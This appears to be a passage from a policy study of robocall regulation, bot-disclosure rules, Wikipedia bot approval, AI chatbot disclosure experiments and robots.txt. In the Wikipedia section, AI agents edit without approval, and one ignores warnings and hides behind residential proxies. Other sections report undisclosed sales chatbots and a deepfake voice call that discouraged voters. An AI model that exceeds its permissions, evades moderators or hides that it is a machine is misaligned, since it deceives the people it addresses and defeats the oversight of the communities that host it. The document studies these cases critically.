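At first the Registry worked well. The FTC's *Additional Report to Congress* (2009) counted more than 191 million numbers, almost four times as many as in late 2003. It also cites an October 2007 Harris poll in which 72 per cent of respondents said they had registered. Of those, more than 90 per cent reported fewer sales calls, and 18 per cent reported none. The poll relied on people's memories, which may not match the number of calls they received. The DMA's conduct is better evidence. In November 2006 it stopped accepting names for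 its list in most states because the Registry had made the list "duplicative", and it asked other organisations to send people to the government's website. It kept the list open in Maine, Pennsylvania and Wyoming, where state law had made it the official one.

The Registry succeeded with the firms that had the most to lose. In *The Importance of Self-Regulation*, a speech to the telemarketers' association, FTC commissioner Rosch (2007) says that most firms complied, but others looked for loopholes. The rules let a company call its existing customers, so the bed seller Craftmatic ran a prize draw that collected entrants' telephone numbers, then made hundreds of thousands of calls to them. It paid $4.4 million to settle the case. The satellite broadcaster DirecTV paid $5.3 million over calls by companies it had hired, in a case that established that a seller is responsible for its contractors.

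The Registry also covered less than many people thought. Debt collectors, pollsters, charities and political campaigns could still call listed numbers, and a company could call a customer for eighteen months after a purchase. In 2009 the FTC received scores of complaints about calls from the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns, which the Registry allowed.

Self-regulation was still useful after the federal rules took effect. By 2007 the association that had sued to stop the rules was drafting standards to help its members follow them. Rosch compared this with an earlier federal rule that required funeral homes to give customers a price list. Ten years after that rule took effect, as few as 23 per cent of homes may have been complying. The FTC then let offenders avoid a lawsuit by paying and taking training that their trade association ran. When FTC staff posed as customers at 100 funeral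 homes in 2006, they found violations at 12. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an industry code can work well when a law backs it.

### Calls that nobody could trace

The Registry worked only if officials could find the company behind a call. The amended rules therefore required telemarketers to transmit caller ID, which the FTC compared to the return address on a letter. Honest firms complied, but new technology was making it easy to send a false number.

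Internet telephone services let a caller's own software, rather than the local exchange, supply the caller ID number, so a caller could make the display show almost anything. They also made calls very cheap and let people abroad call Americans as easily as people in the United States could. The FTC brought its first case over false caller ID in May 2006, against a company selling mortgages. A year later Rosch mentioned press reports of sales calls from overseas, but said complaints did not yet show a widespread problem.

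By then, automatic diallers let companies that ignored the Registry make millions of calls at little cost. Many of these were robocalls, in which a machine dials the number and plays a recorded or artificial voice. Since September 2009 the FTC has generally forbidden recorded sales calls unless the recipient has agreed in writing beforehand. This changed the rule for such calls from opt-out to opt-in, but it did not help identify people who broke it.

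The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes "neighborhood spoofing", in which a call from a stranger displays a local number. Other callers imitate banks or government agencies. People who had learned to screen calls by number were now trusting information that the caller could fake.

The restraint condition shows why large fines achieved so little. Until now the loss *L* has been something the offender really suffers. A fine is a loss only if someone collects it, so let *q* be the chance of that. The law then restrains a caller only if

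*G* < *p* × *q* × *L*.

In an illustrative case, a campaign makes 40 million calls and earns a tenth of a cent on each, or $40,000. If the fine is $10 million, the chance of identification is 2 per cent and officials collect one fine in ten, the expected cost is only $20,000. Actual enforcement has also been weak. Between 2003 and September 2009, the government's database received 7.3 million complaints about unwanted calls, and the FTC had brought 61 cases by the end of 2009, or about one for every 120,000 complaints. The FCC cannot sue to collect its own fines and has to ask the Department of Justice, which often cannot find the offender. The department pursued two of the nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. Neither agency collected any of the penalties imposed in 2023.

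The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 had made it illegal to send misleading caller ID "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". The wording allows honest uses, such as a doctor who calls from a personal phone but displays the surgery's number, or a domestic violence shelter that hides its own. But someone who had already falsified a number to commit fraud had little reason to fear another law, especially if they called from abroad. The FTC says that a "significant proportion, if not the majority" of illegal robocalls come from overseas.

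### How telephone companies sign calls

In December 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which raised the penalties for illegal robocalls and required telephone companies to authenticate caller ID. The system they use is called STIR/SHAKEN, after two sets of technical standards. The largest companies had to adopt it by June 2021, and most others by the end of 2023. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) explains how it works.

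1. When a customer makes a call, the customer's telephone company decides how far it can vouch for the number on display, and grades the call A, B or C.
2. The company puts the number, its own name and the grade into a small data file, and adds a digital signature that only it can produce.
3. The file travels with the call through any other companies on the way, together with the location of a public key for checking the signature.
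4. The recipient's company uses that key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the number.
5. The recipient's company combines the result with its own data on calling patterns, then connects the call, labels it as likely spam or blocks it.

| Grade | What the signing company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
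| B, partial | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number |
| C, gateway | Neither, as with many calls that arrive from foreign networks |

To sign calls, a company needs a digital certificate from one of eleven approved issuers. The certificate confirms that the signature belongs to the company. Certificates expire, so companies have to keep proving that they are entitled to one.

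A valid signature does not mean that the number is true. Suppose a fraudster abroad displays the number of a bank in Ohio. The first American company to receive the call may sign it with a C. The signature is genuine, but the recipient's company can learn from it only who let the call into the country. That still helps investigators, who then know whom to ask.

Call signing works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call that passes through older equipment can arrive without its signature. The largest carriers had almost completed the change by early 2026, but only about 45 per cent of all call traffic was fully signed, according to the Congressional Research Service. Text messages have no equivalent system.

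The grades are also only as reliable as the companies that assign them, and a company that earns money from every call has a reason to give A grades too easily. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the standards for each grade into its rules and to forbid certain grading practices. The proposal would also require companies to investigate the companies that send them calls and to block unsigned internet calls at every stage of the route (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

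Finally, a signature doesn't show the purpose of a call. A swindler who legitimately rents a phone number can receive an A, just as a spammer with a new domain can pass every e-mail check. Blocking the number afterwards does little good, because robocallers spread each campaign over thousands of numbers and often place few calls from each, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

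Call signing probably did some good. The Congressional Research Service cites an industry estimate that high-volume, spoofed and illegal calls fell by about 11 per cent between 2021 and 2022. But it cautions that the effect on the total is hard to isolate, because volumes fluctuate and often recover once callers find a way round a new defence.

### Making the carriers answerable

Because officials often failed to find the callers, they turned to the companies that carried the calls. When investigators suspect an illegal campaign, an industry group asks the recipient's telephone company which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. Each company has 24 hours to respond. The company where the call began must then investigate its customer and stop any illegal calls.

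A company that refuses to help can be removed from the Robocall Mitigation Database, where every voice provider must describe what it does to prevent illegal calls. Other companies may not accept calls directly from a provider that is missing from the database, so removal effectively puts it out of business. In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 providers that had turned up in investigations of suspicious calls, and then more than 1,200 others. This resembles the Usenet Death Penalty, in which volunteers cut off a whole provider because of some of its customers. For telephone providers, however, a public regulator makes the decision, and the FCC had first given 2,411 of them a chance to correct their filings or explain themselves.

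These measures restore some ability to identify and punish those responsible, because a telephone company is easier to find than a caller and has a business to lose. But a small provider can be easy to replace. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) describes a database of over 11,000 filings and proposes ways to stop removed companies from getting back in. Bills in Congress would require providers to post a bond of up to $100,000, which would give the government something to collect and make it more expensive to start again under a new name. The bond might also burden small honest providers. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications firms from direct access to American telephone numbers, citing scam calls and espionage.

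Americans still received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, compared with 52.8 billion the year before, and the annual total has stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. They received about 4.35 billion in July 2026, the highest monthly total in a year, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). But the total for the twelve months to July, 48.7 billion, was the lowest for any such period since September 2022.

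All these figures come from YouMail, which sells call blocking and estimates the national total from calls to its own users. It benefits when the problem looks large, and people who install call blocking may receive more unwanted calls than others. The trend is therefore more reliable than the totals. The totals also include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders and school closure notices. YouMail classed 49 per cent of the calls in July, or 2.13 billion, as telemarketing or suspected scams. One campaign offering "pre-approved" loans accounted for more than 40 million.

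These counts show that a list of people who object does not stop callers who never check it. They cannot show whether the Registry still deters the firms it was designed for, because a legitimate company that stops calling does not appear in them.

### Artificial voices

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in an AI-generated imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The voice suggested that they skip the primary and "save" their votes for the general election. The next month the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 act, so callers who use them need the same consent as callers who play recordings. They must also identify themselves at the start of the call and give a contact number, and sales calls must include an automated way to opt out.

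The FCC could move within weeks because it was interpreting a word that Congress had written more than thirty years earlier. This supports Lemley's view that existing law can often deal with a new technology. It also weakens the argument that a rule must wait until people have settled their own expectations, since requiring consent left people free to accept such calls if they came to like them. The penalty again fell on a carrier, Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls. It agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

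The ruling does not require callers to disclose that a voice is artificial. In September 2024, the FCC proposed defining AI-generated calls and adding further consumer protections (FCC, 2024). The QUIET Act, a bill in Congress, would require robocallers to disclose when they use AI to imitate a human.

Fraudsters can copy a relative's voice from online recordings and call one person to beg for money, and it is also unclear whether the law treats this as a robocall. The Congressional Research Service says such a call is not legally a robocall unless the fraudster uses an automatic dialler. That reading is questionable, because the act requires consent for calls to mobile phones that use either an automatic dialler or an artificial voice. Call signing would not help much either, because it checks the number, not who or what is speaking.

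Where the law depends on consent, much of its effect depends on how people give and withdraw that consent. The FCC tried to stop a single online form from counting as consent to calls from a group of sellers. A federal appeals court struck that rule down in January 2025, before it took effect, and the FCC repealed it that July.

Withdrawing consent has also become harder in some cases. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) describes new rules that took effect on 25 November 2026. Callers previously had to honour any reasonable request to stop, but they may now accept requests through only one method, such as a website, if they state it clearly. They may also treat a refusal of one type of informational message, such as a delivery notice, as applying only to that type. Anyone who opts out of a marketing call still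 opts out of all the company's marketing. If a person tells an AI voice to stop calling, the request may therefore have no legal effect, even though the software could easily understand it.

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked the FCC to let political callers ring mobile phones with recorded or AI-generated voices without prior consent. According to the Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed the same conditions that already apply to such calls to home landlines. Each caller could call a number no more than three times in thirty days and would have to offer an automated opt-out. Each would also keep its own do-not-call list, which raises the old problem of having to refuse callers one at a time.

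The group argues that the present rules stifle political speech and that AI voices would help it reach voters in more languages. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) quotes Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who expected campaigns to use the technology to deceive voters. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the National Consumer Law Center (Rouzer, 2026), also warned of more unwanted calls and of imitations of recognisable voices. Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply, but they could be enforced only after the call.

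The proposed limit is also weaker than it looks because it applies to each caller separately. Ten political groups could together make thirty calls a month to the same person without breaking it, and the person would have to opt out ten times. The FCC had not ruled by 20 October, two weeks before the midterm elections.

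## Bot accounts: community rules, platform rules and disclosure laws

The FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices did not settle whether a person has a right to know that the caller is a machine. Website users had already faced that question for two decades, because software can run an account that looks like a person's. Some of these bot accounts post earthquake warnings or repair vandalism, while others pose as voters or satisfied customers. Bot operators mostly follow the strict rules made by Wikipedia's volunteer editors, but many ignore the similar-looking rules of large social platforms.

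### How Wikipedia licenses a bot

Wikipedia's first bot appeared in 2002. In March 2006, a Bot Approvals Group of seven volunteers began vetting bots for the English edition, according to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's newspaper. Wikipedia's bot policy sets out the vetting procedure.

1. The would-be operator posts a public request that describes exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that other editors want it done. Applicants should be editors in good standing who know that kind of work.
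2. A member of the group usually authorises a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes, and anyone may comment.
3. The group approves or declines the task. Approval covers that task alone, and a completely new one usually needs another request.
4. A senior volunteer, called a bureaucrat, adds a "bot" flag to the account.
5. The bot works only from its own account, which usually has "Bot" at the end of its name. The account's page identifies the operator, who answers for everything the bot does.
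6. If the bot misbehaves, other editors contact the operator or use a stop button, if there is one. Any administrator can block the account, and can block an unapproved bot without further discussion.

In the policy, one editor compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without one get into trouble however well they drive, and having one doesn't entitle them to run anybody over.

The procedure grew out of what editors already expected of each other. A bot must be harmless and useful, and may perform "only tasks for which there is consensus". The policy still describes the usual speed limit, twenty edits a minute, as a generally accepted norm. An unwritten norm would have worked badly because a faulty bot can damage thousands of pages before anyone objects. The trial lets people object while the damage is still small.

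The rules are enforceable partly because Wikipedia's software records every edit under the account or address that made it, and other editors can reverse it. Operators are also usually experienced editors with a reputation to protect. Declared bots get a flag that lifts some technical limits and hides their edits from the default list of recent changes, which volunteers patrol. An undeclared bot has to work slowly and risks being noticed, so an operator with a useful task does better by declaring the bot.

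### An agent that had not applied

*TomWikiAssist*, an article in The Wikipedian, a newsletter about Wikipedia, describes an account of that name that wrote articles on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March 2026. The account replied that it was an agent built with Anthropic's model Claude, and said so on its user page. Editors blocked it anyway. Gizmodo reported that the agent later wrote on a blog that it had not applied for approval, and called the block "fair".

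The agent also named a supposed operator, but editors could not tell whether the name was correct, and Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's identity. A policy that relies on a named operator works only if operators identify themselves. Less than two weeks later, editors blocked a second suspected agent that had disclosed nothing, ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

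Editors caught both accounts quickly, but older bots were easier to spot because they worked so fast, while an agent can edit at a human pace, one article at a time. Applying for approval may also be of little use, since editors are unlikely to approve a bot that chooses its own subjects and writes its own articles. Editors also adopted a stronger guideline on AI-written text. The earlier version only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one lets editors use language models to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own.

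### Platform rules and voluntary labels

The social platform X, formerly Twitter, has bot rules that are in some ways as strict as Wikipedia's. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, a bot may reply to or message only people who have asked for contact or clearly shown that they want it, and it must stop when they ask. This opt-in rule is stricter than the one Congress chose for e-mail. Running an AI reply bot requires X's written approval first. X's *Developer Agreement* also requires bots that use its official interface to carry an "Automated" label, state in their profiles who runs them, and link to an account managed by a person.

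X, by contrast, does not examine bots before they start, apart from AI reply bots and some advertising campaigns, so the label depends on the operator's honesty. Twitter began testing labels in September 2021 and opened them to developers in February 2022, as Peters reported in *Twitter is now letting developers add labels to bot accounts*. At the time, the company described the label as "opt-in only" and said it would not audit accounts using it, according to *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots*, a post by Ayrshare, which sells posting software. X's rules now require the label, but X still states in *About automated account labels* that it appears once an account accepts an invitation to a test group.

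Voluntary labels mostly identify the bots that cause the least trouble. An account that posts weather reports loses nothing by carrying one, but a label would defeat the purpose of one that poses as a voter. Spammers ignored the "ADV:" label for the same reason. Labels might even help bots that pose as people, because readers who are used to seeing bots labelled may assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person.

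Enforcement used to be weak. *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024) cites a 2018 paper in which researchers detected 849 bots in a year-old dataset and found that Twitter had suspended only 153. The company, now called X, has since removed far more accounts. It told British MPs that it suspended 800 million in 2024 for manipulation and spam, according to *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026). In July 2026 it removed another 42,000 that used chatbots to reply automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* reports that some spammers were using Grok, X's built-in chatbot, to write their replies. The suspension figures reflect how hard people are trying to get in, but they don't measure how many bots remain. A suspended operator can often open another account, whereas a Wikipedia editor who loses a good reputation may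 have spent years earning it.

Volunteers moderate Reddit's thousands of communities, and users have written their own guidelines for bots, the "Bottiquette". Users reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to a bot's comments, and two websites count these votes. Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, used the counts to find 3,389 bots with at least ten votes each, including moderators' assistants, joke bots and bots that looked things up for users. The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and was falling by early 2022, more than a year before Reddit began charging for access to its data.

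The votes are a mild but real response from other users, which is unusual on a large platform. They provide little information about bots that pretend to be people. Sun and colleagues warn that their data probably undercount these bots, because an operator may delete the account before it collects ten votes.

In March 2026 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a formal rule under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted bots would carry an "[App]" label, and Reddit would check that a person was behind selected accounts. The labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). The human check matters more than the label because it puts a burden on accounts that don't disclose whether they are automated.

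### Why nobody knows how many accounts are bots

Published figures for Twitter and X range from less than 5 per cent to nearly half.

- Twitter itself reported that false or spam accounts made up less than 5 per cent of the daily users to whom it could show advertisements. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of social media sentiment, sets this beside a research dataset in which 43 per cent of accounts carry a bot label.
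- An early academic estimate, cited in *Just Another Day on Twitter* (2023), was that 9 to 15 per cent of accounts behaved like bots.
- Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, found an average of about 20 per cent among some 200 million users who posted about seven events, and 43 per cent for the 2020 US elections.
- Elon Musk's lawyers claimed during the dispute over his purchase of Twitter that 33 per cent of "visible accounts" were false or spam, according to *Unmasking Social Bots* (2024).
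- *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) classed 44,121 of 93,499 accounts in its sample as bots.

These figures cover different populations. Twitter's includes people and bots that used the service on a given day, even if they only read. Most researchers see only accounts that post, often on subjects that attract bots. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 daily users are bots. If 40 of the bots and 100 of the 950 people post about an election, bots are 5 per cent of users but 29 per cent of the accounts in the discussion. The 43 per cent in the labelled dataset is an even weaker guide to how common bots are, because it depends on which accounts the compilers chose to collect.

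Definitions differ too. Twitter counted false and spam accounts, which a person may run by hand. Ng and Carley count every automated account, including one in their data that posted public health information during the pandemic.

Detection tools also make mistakes. Let *b* be the true share of bots, *s* the share of bots that a tool catches, and *f* the share of people whom it wrongly flags. The tool then reports

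*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*).

If 5 per cent of accounts are bots, and the tool catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 15 per cent of people, it will flag 18 per cent of all accounts, most of them belonging to people. These error rates are illustrative, but they show that even a fairly good tool can exaggerate a small share several times over. When the activist study used a stricter threshold, the share of retweets attributed to bots fell only from 51 to 48 per cent. The result therefore did not depend much on the exact threshold, but the tool could still have been wrong about the accounts it scored highest.

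Even the newer papers mostly rely on old data. The tweets Ng and Carley studied date from around 2020, and X ended free data access for researchers in 2023, before chatbots made convincing replies so easy to produce. *Just Another Day on Twitter* concludes that a fair assessment would need complete access to the company's internal database. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether X's rules and mass suspensions are reducing the share of bots.

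### What it costs to admit to being a machine

A bot that people find useful may lose nothing by disclosing that it is automated. Sun and colleagues note that Reddit users often play along with openly automated bots. Disclosure is more likely to hurt a bot that needs to persuade people.

The best-known evidence comes from a field experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), reported in *Machines vs. Humans*. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a tightly scripted sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. Some chatbots never disclosed that they were bots, and others disclosed it at different points in the call, according to the publisher's summary, INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*.

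Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot's identity before the conversation reduced purchases by 79.7 per cent, which implies that a disclosed chatbot sold slightly less than an inexperienced worker. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended calls sooner, and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

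Suppose a seller makes 100,000 such calls without disclosing that the caller is a machine, sells to 1 per cent of customers, and earns $50 on each sale. Disclosing at the start would reduce its profit from $50,000 to about $10,000. Under the restraint condition, the likely penalty for hiding the machine would therefore have to exceed about $40,000. A firm that discloses voluntarily also risks losing business to rivals that don't.

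Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to prejudice against machines, since the chatbots were objectively competent. They report that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss. But customers may have good reasons to hurry any sales call, and disclosure helps them most before they have decided how much time to give it, so late disclosure costs the seller less partly because it is less useful to the customer.

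In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. In this game, each player gains by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. About half played another person and half played a learning algorithm. Within each group, the researchers told some participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or an algorithm and misled the rest.

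| | Told their partner was human | Told their partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was a bot | 160 people | 188 people |

Overall, people cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with bots and 41 per cent with humans. The algorithm was better at sustaining cooperation because it rewarded cooperation and forgave occasional lapses. Disclosure lowered cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage. There was no clear difference in the first round, but a gap opened in the second and lasted through the 50th, even though the bots behaved well. The researchers told another 190 people that players did better when they treated the bot as a human, but this made no difference.

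The paper discusses whether people might accept being deceived for the sake of better results, as orchestras accept auditions behind a screen. A machine cannot ask for this permission during a conversation without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on the policy in advance. Brent Mittelstadt, quoted by Nature Middle East (2019), hoped that society would instead "default to a right to know in most situations".

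Later work suggests that familiarity with AI has not removed these drawbacks. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran economic games with 3,552 people. Players were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions. When they were unsure whether it was, they behaved as they did with humans. Players were also more willing to hand their own decisions to ChatGPT when nobody would find out.

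*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work. Those who disclosed it were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but those exposed by someone else lost even more trust. Disclosing is therefore the better choice only for those who are likely to be found out. Neither paper repeated the sales experiment, so the loss from disclosing a sales chatbot today could be larger or smaller than 80 per cent.

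### Google Duplex: a promise under pressure

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. It said "um" and "uh" like a person, and in the demonstration it did not tell the people who answered that it was a machine. Critics called this deceptive. Two days later Google said it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in". When Google showed Duplex to journalists that June, the system began the calls by identifying itself as Google's automated service and saying it was recording.

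It is harder to judge whether Google kept the promise afterwards. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) reports that Duplex claimed Irish heritage and denied being a robot in tests by the New York Times in 2019. But the newspaper's own article, *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (Chen and Metz, 2019), reports that Google confirmed the caller was a person in a call centre, which means the denial was true. At the time, about a quarter of Duplex calls began with a human caller.

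Stanford HAI also cites tests by The Verge, in which Duplex routinely fooled the people it called. Either some calls did not identify the caller clearly enough, or busy restaurant staff missed a quick disclosure at the start. The promise changed how Google introduced its calls, but people still did not always know they were talking to a machine.

Public objection worked on Google because everyone knew whose product it was, and the company had a reputation to lose. An unknown firm selling loans by chatbot faces no such pressure. Stanford HAI proposed a rule that would cover both, requiring any autonomous AI to identify itself when asked and prove it with a cryptographic token. This would help people who suspect they are dealing with a machine and think to ask, but it would do less for those who suspect nothing. Someone would also still have to catch the systems that gave false answers.

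### California's bot law

California passed its bot law in September 2018, a few months after the Duplex demonstration, and it took effect in July 2019. The law forbids using a bot to communicate online with people in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

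The law is much narrower than a duty to disclose. A prosecutor has to show intent to deceive people about both what the bot is and what it tells them, so a chatbot that poses as a saleswoman but describes the product accurately may be lawful. The law defines a bot as an online account whose activity is all or almost all automated, which leaves out accounts that people and software run together. It also appears to leave out telephone calls, including those made by Duplex and by the chatbots in the sales experiment. It covers bots that spread rumours or pretend to be friends only if they are used to seek a sale or a vote.

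Legislators also removed a provision that would have made platforms investigate reports of undisclosed bots, so enforcement depends on finding the operators. The law has no penalty of its own and is enforced through California's general law against unfair business practices. The state's attorney general announced no case under it in its first six years. Deterrence is an unlikely explanation, given the number of bots on the platforms, though some companies with lawyers probably added a disclosure to their chatbots to be safe. Newer state laws on AI disclosure go further.

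### The ticket-bot law

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, restricts how bots are used to buy tickets but does not require anyone to disclose that they are bots. Ticket resellers had used software to buy up tickets to popular events within seconds, evading the limit on how many each customer could buy. The act forbids getting around the technical controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce such limits or keep its queue fair. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the person selling them took part or should have known. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. The act does not limit resale prices or prohibit software that stays within the ticket seller's limits.

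Violations of this law are easier to prove than violations of California's, because the ticket seller's records show the purchases and the broker has to offer the tickets for sale under some name. But the FTC brought its first cases only in January 2021, against three New York brokers. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers had to pay only about $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The FTC brought its next case in August 2025, accusing a Maryland broker of using thousands of accounts to buy more than 379,000 tickets in about a year.

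The next month the FTC sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. It alleged that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed its limits because it earned fees when they bought the tickets and again when they resold them on its site.

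## Web crawlers: a voluntary file of instructions

Ticket sellers enforce their limits with software, and Congress made it illegal to get around that software. Websites instead long relied on asking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay out. The site's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone in a text file called robots.txt. No law required crawlers to follow the file, but the main search engines did for decades.

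### An agreement among robot authors

Crawlers caused trouble soon after the web began. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes crawlers, then called robots, that swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, wandered through endless pages that a server generated on demand, or set off scripts that cast votes. Martijn Koster, who ran a website that crawlers had overwhelmed, proposed a file of instructions for crawlers in 1993. On 30 June 1994, most of the people who wrote crawlers agreed on a version through their mailing list. The document states that nobody enforces the standard and that some crawlers may not use it.

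Three days later, Koster (1994) told an online forum in *ANNOUNCE* that the people behind most robots then running already used the file or had promised to. Agreement was easy because few people wrote crawlers, many of the writers were on the same mailing list, and the file often kept their crawlers away from useless pages.

The file below is for an imaginary newspaper. GPTBot is the crawler that collects training material for OpenAI's models.

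```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/
```

A crawler looks for the group of lines that names it and follows only those lines. GPTBot may fetch only the newspaper's press pages, because the longer of two matching paths takes precedence. Every other crawler follows the group marked with an asterisk and may fetch everything except the drafts. If no group applies to a crawler, it may fetch any page.

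The file works as an opt-out rule. A site owner who wants to appear in search results but not in AI training data has to learn the name of each AI company's crawler and list it there, much as American households once had to refuse telemarketers one company at a time.

Developers interpreted the rules differently for 25 years, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published an official version as RFC 9309. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster et al., 2022) settled several details. For example, it requires a crawler to stay away from the whole site when a server error prevents it from reading the file. It also states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Owners should protect private pages by other means, because listing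 a page in a public file reveals its location.

### Why search engines obeyed

Search engines gave up little by obeying the file, since few sites wanted to keep them out. They were also easy to identify, because a handful of companies did most of the crawling and their crawlers sent identifying names to the sites they visited. Any site owner could check the server's records to see whether they had fetched a forbidden page.

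Above all, both search engines and site owners gained from crawling. A search engine copied a site's pages and sent back readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) describes an earlier study of over 7,500 sites, which found that owners gave popular search engines more access than other crawlers.

Some publishers disputed this trade long before AI companies arrived. Fox (2026) recalls in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* that news publishers sued Google for linking to their stories, asked it to pay for including them, and helped design a more elaborate set of instructions that never caught on. Some sites decided that opting out was not worth losing part of their audience. The norm therefore covered requests to stay away but never came to include payment.

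### When the visitors stopped coming

AI companies copy web pages mainly to train models and to help a model answer a question with current information. Either way, the user may get what they need without visiting the site.

*terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new system of consent and payment on the web, cites a Pew Research Center study of 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent when there was no summary. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 per cent of visits with a summary. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and Google may show summaries more often for questions that people can settle quickly anyway.

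Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, estimated how many pages each company's crawlers fetched in June 2025 for every visitor the company sent back to the sites. The figure was about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers. Its method also missed some visits from mobile apps, so the figures for AI companies may be too high, but the gap is so wide that missed visits are unlikely to explain all of it.

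Let *v* be the value of one visitor to a site, *k* the cost of serving one page to a crawler, and *n* the number of pages the crawler fetches for each visitor. The site gains from admitting the crawler only if

*v* > *n* × *k*.

The table uses Cloudflare's estimates and assumes, for illustration, that a visitor is worth 2 cents and serving a page costs a hundredth of a cent.

| Company | Pages fetched per visitor | Cost per visitor | Does the site gain? |
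|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 0.14 cents | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1,700 | 17 cents | No |
| Anthropic | 73,000 | $7.30 | No |

This leaves out the readers a site loses when an AI answer replaces a visit, and the benefit of being mentioned in AI answers, which some owners want. *terms.txt* notes that sites forbid GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, and also explicitly allow it more often than any other.

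The penalty for ignoring the file also weakened. A search engine has to keep returning to a site, so it loses something when the owner shuts it out. A company that has already trained a model on a page loses much less if the owner forbids its crawler afterwards, because the material stays in the model. The norm lasted while site owners and search engines needed each other, but AI companies had much less reason to follow it.

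Website owners quickly began restricting AI crawlers. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 websites whose text AI developers used for training. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of this text covered by restrictions on AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5 per cent. For the most actively maintained sites, it rose to more than a quarter.

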